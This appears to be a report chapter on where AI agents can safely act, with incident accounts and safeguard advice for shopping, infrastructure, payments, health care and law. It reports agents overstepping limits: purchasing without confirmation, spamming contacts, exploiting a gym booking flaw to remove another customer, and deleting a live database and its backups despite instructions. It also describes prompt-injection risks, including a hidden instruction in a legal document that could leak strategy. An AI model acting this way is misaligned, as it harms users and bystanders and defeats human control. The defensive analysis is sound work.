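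OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but the agent bought something for a journalist without asking. The journalist found out only through an alert from a credit card app, and OpenAI admitted that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. The underlying mistake was easy to make because the shop logins Operator needed to compare prices also let it pay.

In the same week, Operator booked a restaurant and changed a Facebook privacy setting without trouble. When it looked for a cheaper internet plan, it first mistook a $13 discount for a $13 monthly price. After a follow-up question, it gave the right total and warned that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. The user could check all of this before spending anything. Operator was an early preview, so its error rate is a poor guide to newer agents, but a saved card is just as easy to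 overlook today.

Sent messages are hard to take back. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes the software engineer Chris Boyd, who used OpenClaw to email himself a news digest every morning. That was a good use for an agent, since a bad digest would have wasted only a few minutes of his time. When he gave the agent access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts.

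Agents can also harm people who have nothing to do with the user. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued a notice about an agent that booked gym classes. Men's Fitness reports that the user was Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda, who was running OpenClaw with a Claude model. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software and reserved classes weeks beyond the normal booking window.

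Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Android Authority, the agent tested the booking system and found it could cancel other people's places. It removed another customer from the list and couldn't put that person back. ASD was relaying an ABC News report, not its own investigation, so the details need some caution.

The harm was small, but Bird could hardly have prevented it by giving the agent less access to his accounts. The gym's software let one customer cancel another's place, so the agent needed only an ordinary gym login to do it. A tool that could only book and cancel Bird's own classes would have prevented the harm, but most websites don't offer one for agents. ASD therefore recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when it deals with outside services or other users.

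In November 2026, Klarna also launched a personal assistant that shops, makes bookings and handles returns (Klarna, 2026). It drafts email replies for the customer to approve, and The Paypers' *Klarna launches AI assistant for shopping* reports that final decisions stay with the customer. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*, the customer also doesn't pay until the item arrives, which should make a wrong order easier to undo. But only a small group of early users had access at launch, so the assistant has no real track record yet.

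People can sensibly let an agent search, compare prices and fill a basket, preferably without logging in. They should place the order themselves, or give the agent a low-limit payment card that works at only one shop. Approval before payment also protects against attacks from hostile web pages, which still succeeded in 3.7% of attempts when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. An agent shouldn't message other people or change a shared booking without approval, because the user can't always undo the effect on those people.

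### Computer operations

Agents that manage live computer systems can do far more damage than a shopping agent. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. It also deleted the backups stored with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted both and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

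According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. Those instructions relied on the model to follow them, much like the freeze that Replit's agent ignored when it deleted a live database in 2025.

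PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). It reproduces the command, a short web request containing an access token and the name of the storage to delete. Railway already had a feature that delayed deletions so that customers could change their minds, but requests like this one bypassed it. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to cover such requests, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

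PocketOS was lucky that its provider could recover data it couldn't restore itself. Three ordinary precautions would have made the mistake much less serious: a token that worked only in the test environment, a backup in a separate account, and a delay before any deletion. These precautions don't require a better model, and they also protect against a tired engineer's mistakes. Watching the agent would have helped much less, because the deletion took nine seconds.

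In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Standard, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon instead blames a person who had set up access controls wrongly, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It also says the disruption affected one service for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it.

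Both accounts could be true. The agent may have chosen a drastic action that someone had mistakenly given it permission to take. Amazon is right that better permissions would have prevented the outage, but a careful engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a less drastic fix. A firm deciding whether to use an agent has to plan for both its staff's configuration mistakes and the agent's bad decisions, so it hardly matters which of them caused this outage.

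Outsiders also struggle to learn how often agents cause outages. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later series of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it. Firms have good reasons to avoid blaming their own products, and the press covers failures involving AI more than ordinary outages, so neither company statements nor news reports give a trustworthy failure rate.

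Microsoft's network agent and Dayos's support agent carry fewer risks because both need a person's approval for riskier changes. Agents are generally suitable for reading logs, finding the cause of a fault and proposing a repair. They can also carry out a short list of reversible actions without approval, such as restarting one of several identical servers.

An agent with broad access to live systems shouldn't work unattended. If a hospital's database agent mistakenly deletes patients' records, a nurse may have to treat someone without knowing about an allergy while engineers restore the backup.

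### Payments and finance

Moving money is risky because the losses can be large and people are constantly trying to cause them. At Lunar, AI handles many conversations but may not act alone at critical points. Staff review the checks for money laundering and suspicious transactions, and customers must approve larger payments through an identity service such as BankID. Lunar's good customer service results are therefore weak evidence about agents that make payments without human oversight.

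Blocking a payment can do harm too. If an agent wrongly flags a customer for money laundering, she may be unable to pay her rent while the bank investigates. Lunar says it is trying to reduce the number of customers mistakenly held up by checks. The bank loses little from such errors, so it may notice them less than the fraud it misses.

A hospital can let an agent prepare its 2,000 monthly supplier payments without having a clerk reread them all. Suppose ordinary code allows payments only to accounts already on file, and 40 suppliers a month are new or have changed banks. If a clerk spends five minutes confirming each of those accounts by phone, the calls take three hours and 20 minutes a month and cost €100 at €30 an hour. Paying one €4,000 invoice to a false account would cost 40 times as much.

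The clerk should call the phone number in the hospital's own records, since a thief would put his own number in the email. The agent might still overpay a regular supplier, but the supplier can usually return the money or deduct it from the next invoice. A daily limit on payments would reduce the loss from a larger error.

Agents that decide who gets credit or insurance are harder to justify. In Snorkel AI's tests, the best agent listed completed fewer than a third of the difficult insurance underwriting tasks. Applicants may never learn that a mistake caused their refusal, so few will complain, and the firm may wrongly conclude that the agent is doing well. An agent can instead gather the documents and point out what is missing, and leave the decision to a person or to fixed rules that an auditor can check.

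### Health care

In health care, a refund can't make up for many of the worst mistakes. An agent that prepares repeat prescriptions might copy the old dose after a specialist has reduced it. A doctor who checks the prescription against the specialist's change can correct it in seconds, but if the agent sends it straight to the pharmacy, the patient may take the wrong dose for weeks.

A doctor's signature helps only if she checks the prescription, and she might stop checking after approving 100 in a row. The hospital could have ordinary software compare each prescription with the current dose, recorded allergies and recent test results, and show her any differences. She could then spend most of her time on the prescriptions that changed.

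Where the law reserves prescribing for licensed clinicians, an agent can't prescribe unattended. Elsewhere, a hospital would need strong evidence from its own patients before allowing it. Suppose the hospital ran the agent alongside doctors on 100 prescriptions a day, without using its output. The agent would have to go about 300 days without a serious error for the hospital to be 95% confident that such errors happen less than once in 10,000 prescriptions.

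Administrative tasks can also affect treatment. If a patient asks for an earlier operation, an agent that behaved like the one at the gym might move her up by removing someone else from the list. That person might not find out for months. The agent can safely offer slots that are already free, but software should prevent it from changing another patient's place on the list.

Agents are more suitable for work that a clinician checks before it affects treatment, such as drafting a visit note or collecting test results from several systems. Even then, the clinician has to know what happened during the visit and be able to open the original results. Letting an agent sort patients' messages by urgency is risky, because if it marks a message about chest pain as routine, the message may go unread until morning. The hospital could let the agent move messages up the queue but not down.

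### Law

Legal work is unusually exposed to hostile text because opponents write much of what lawyers read. Suppose a patient sues the hospital, and the hospital's lawyer has an agent search 5,000 documents from the other side. One of them could contain a hidden instruction to ignore a damaging letter. If the agent can also send email, a hidden instruction might make it reveal the hospital's legal strategy to the other side, and that disclosure could not be undone.

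Without email or any other way to send data out, the agent can still save a lot of work. It can sort the documents, quote the relevant passages, and draft a summary that the lawyer checks against the originals. Documents that the agent wrongly discards are harder to catch. If it marks 4,000 as irrelevant, the lawyer can read a random 300 of them. Even if she finds nothing relevant, the agent could have missed as many as about 40 documents, or 1% of the 4,000, at the 95% confidence level. She should therefore search separately for the names and dates that matter most.

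Drafting a contract or a court document is also a reasonable use if the lawyer checks every quotation and cited case. She remains responsible for what she files, even if the agent drafted it. She also needs to track deadlines in a calendar that doesn't depend on the agent, because missing one can end a claim the client would have won.

The lawyer should file documents, accept settlements and write to the other side herself. Each task takes her only minutes once the preparation is done, so an agent acting alone would save little time, and a mistake could bind her client. The agent therefore doesn't need a login for the court's filing system.
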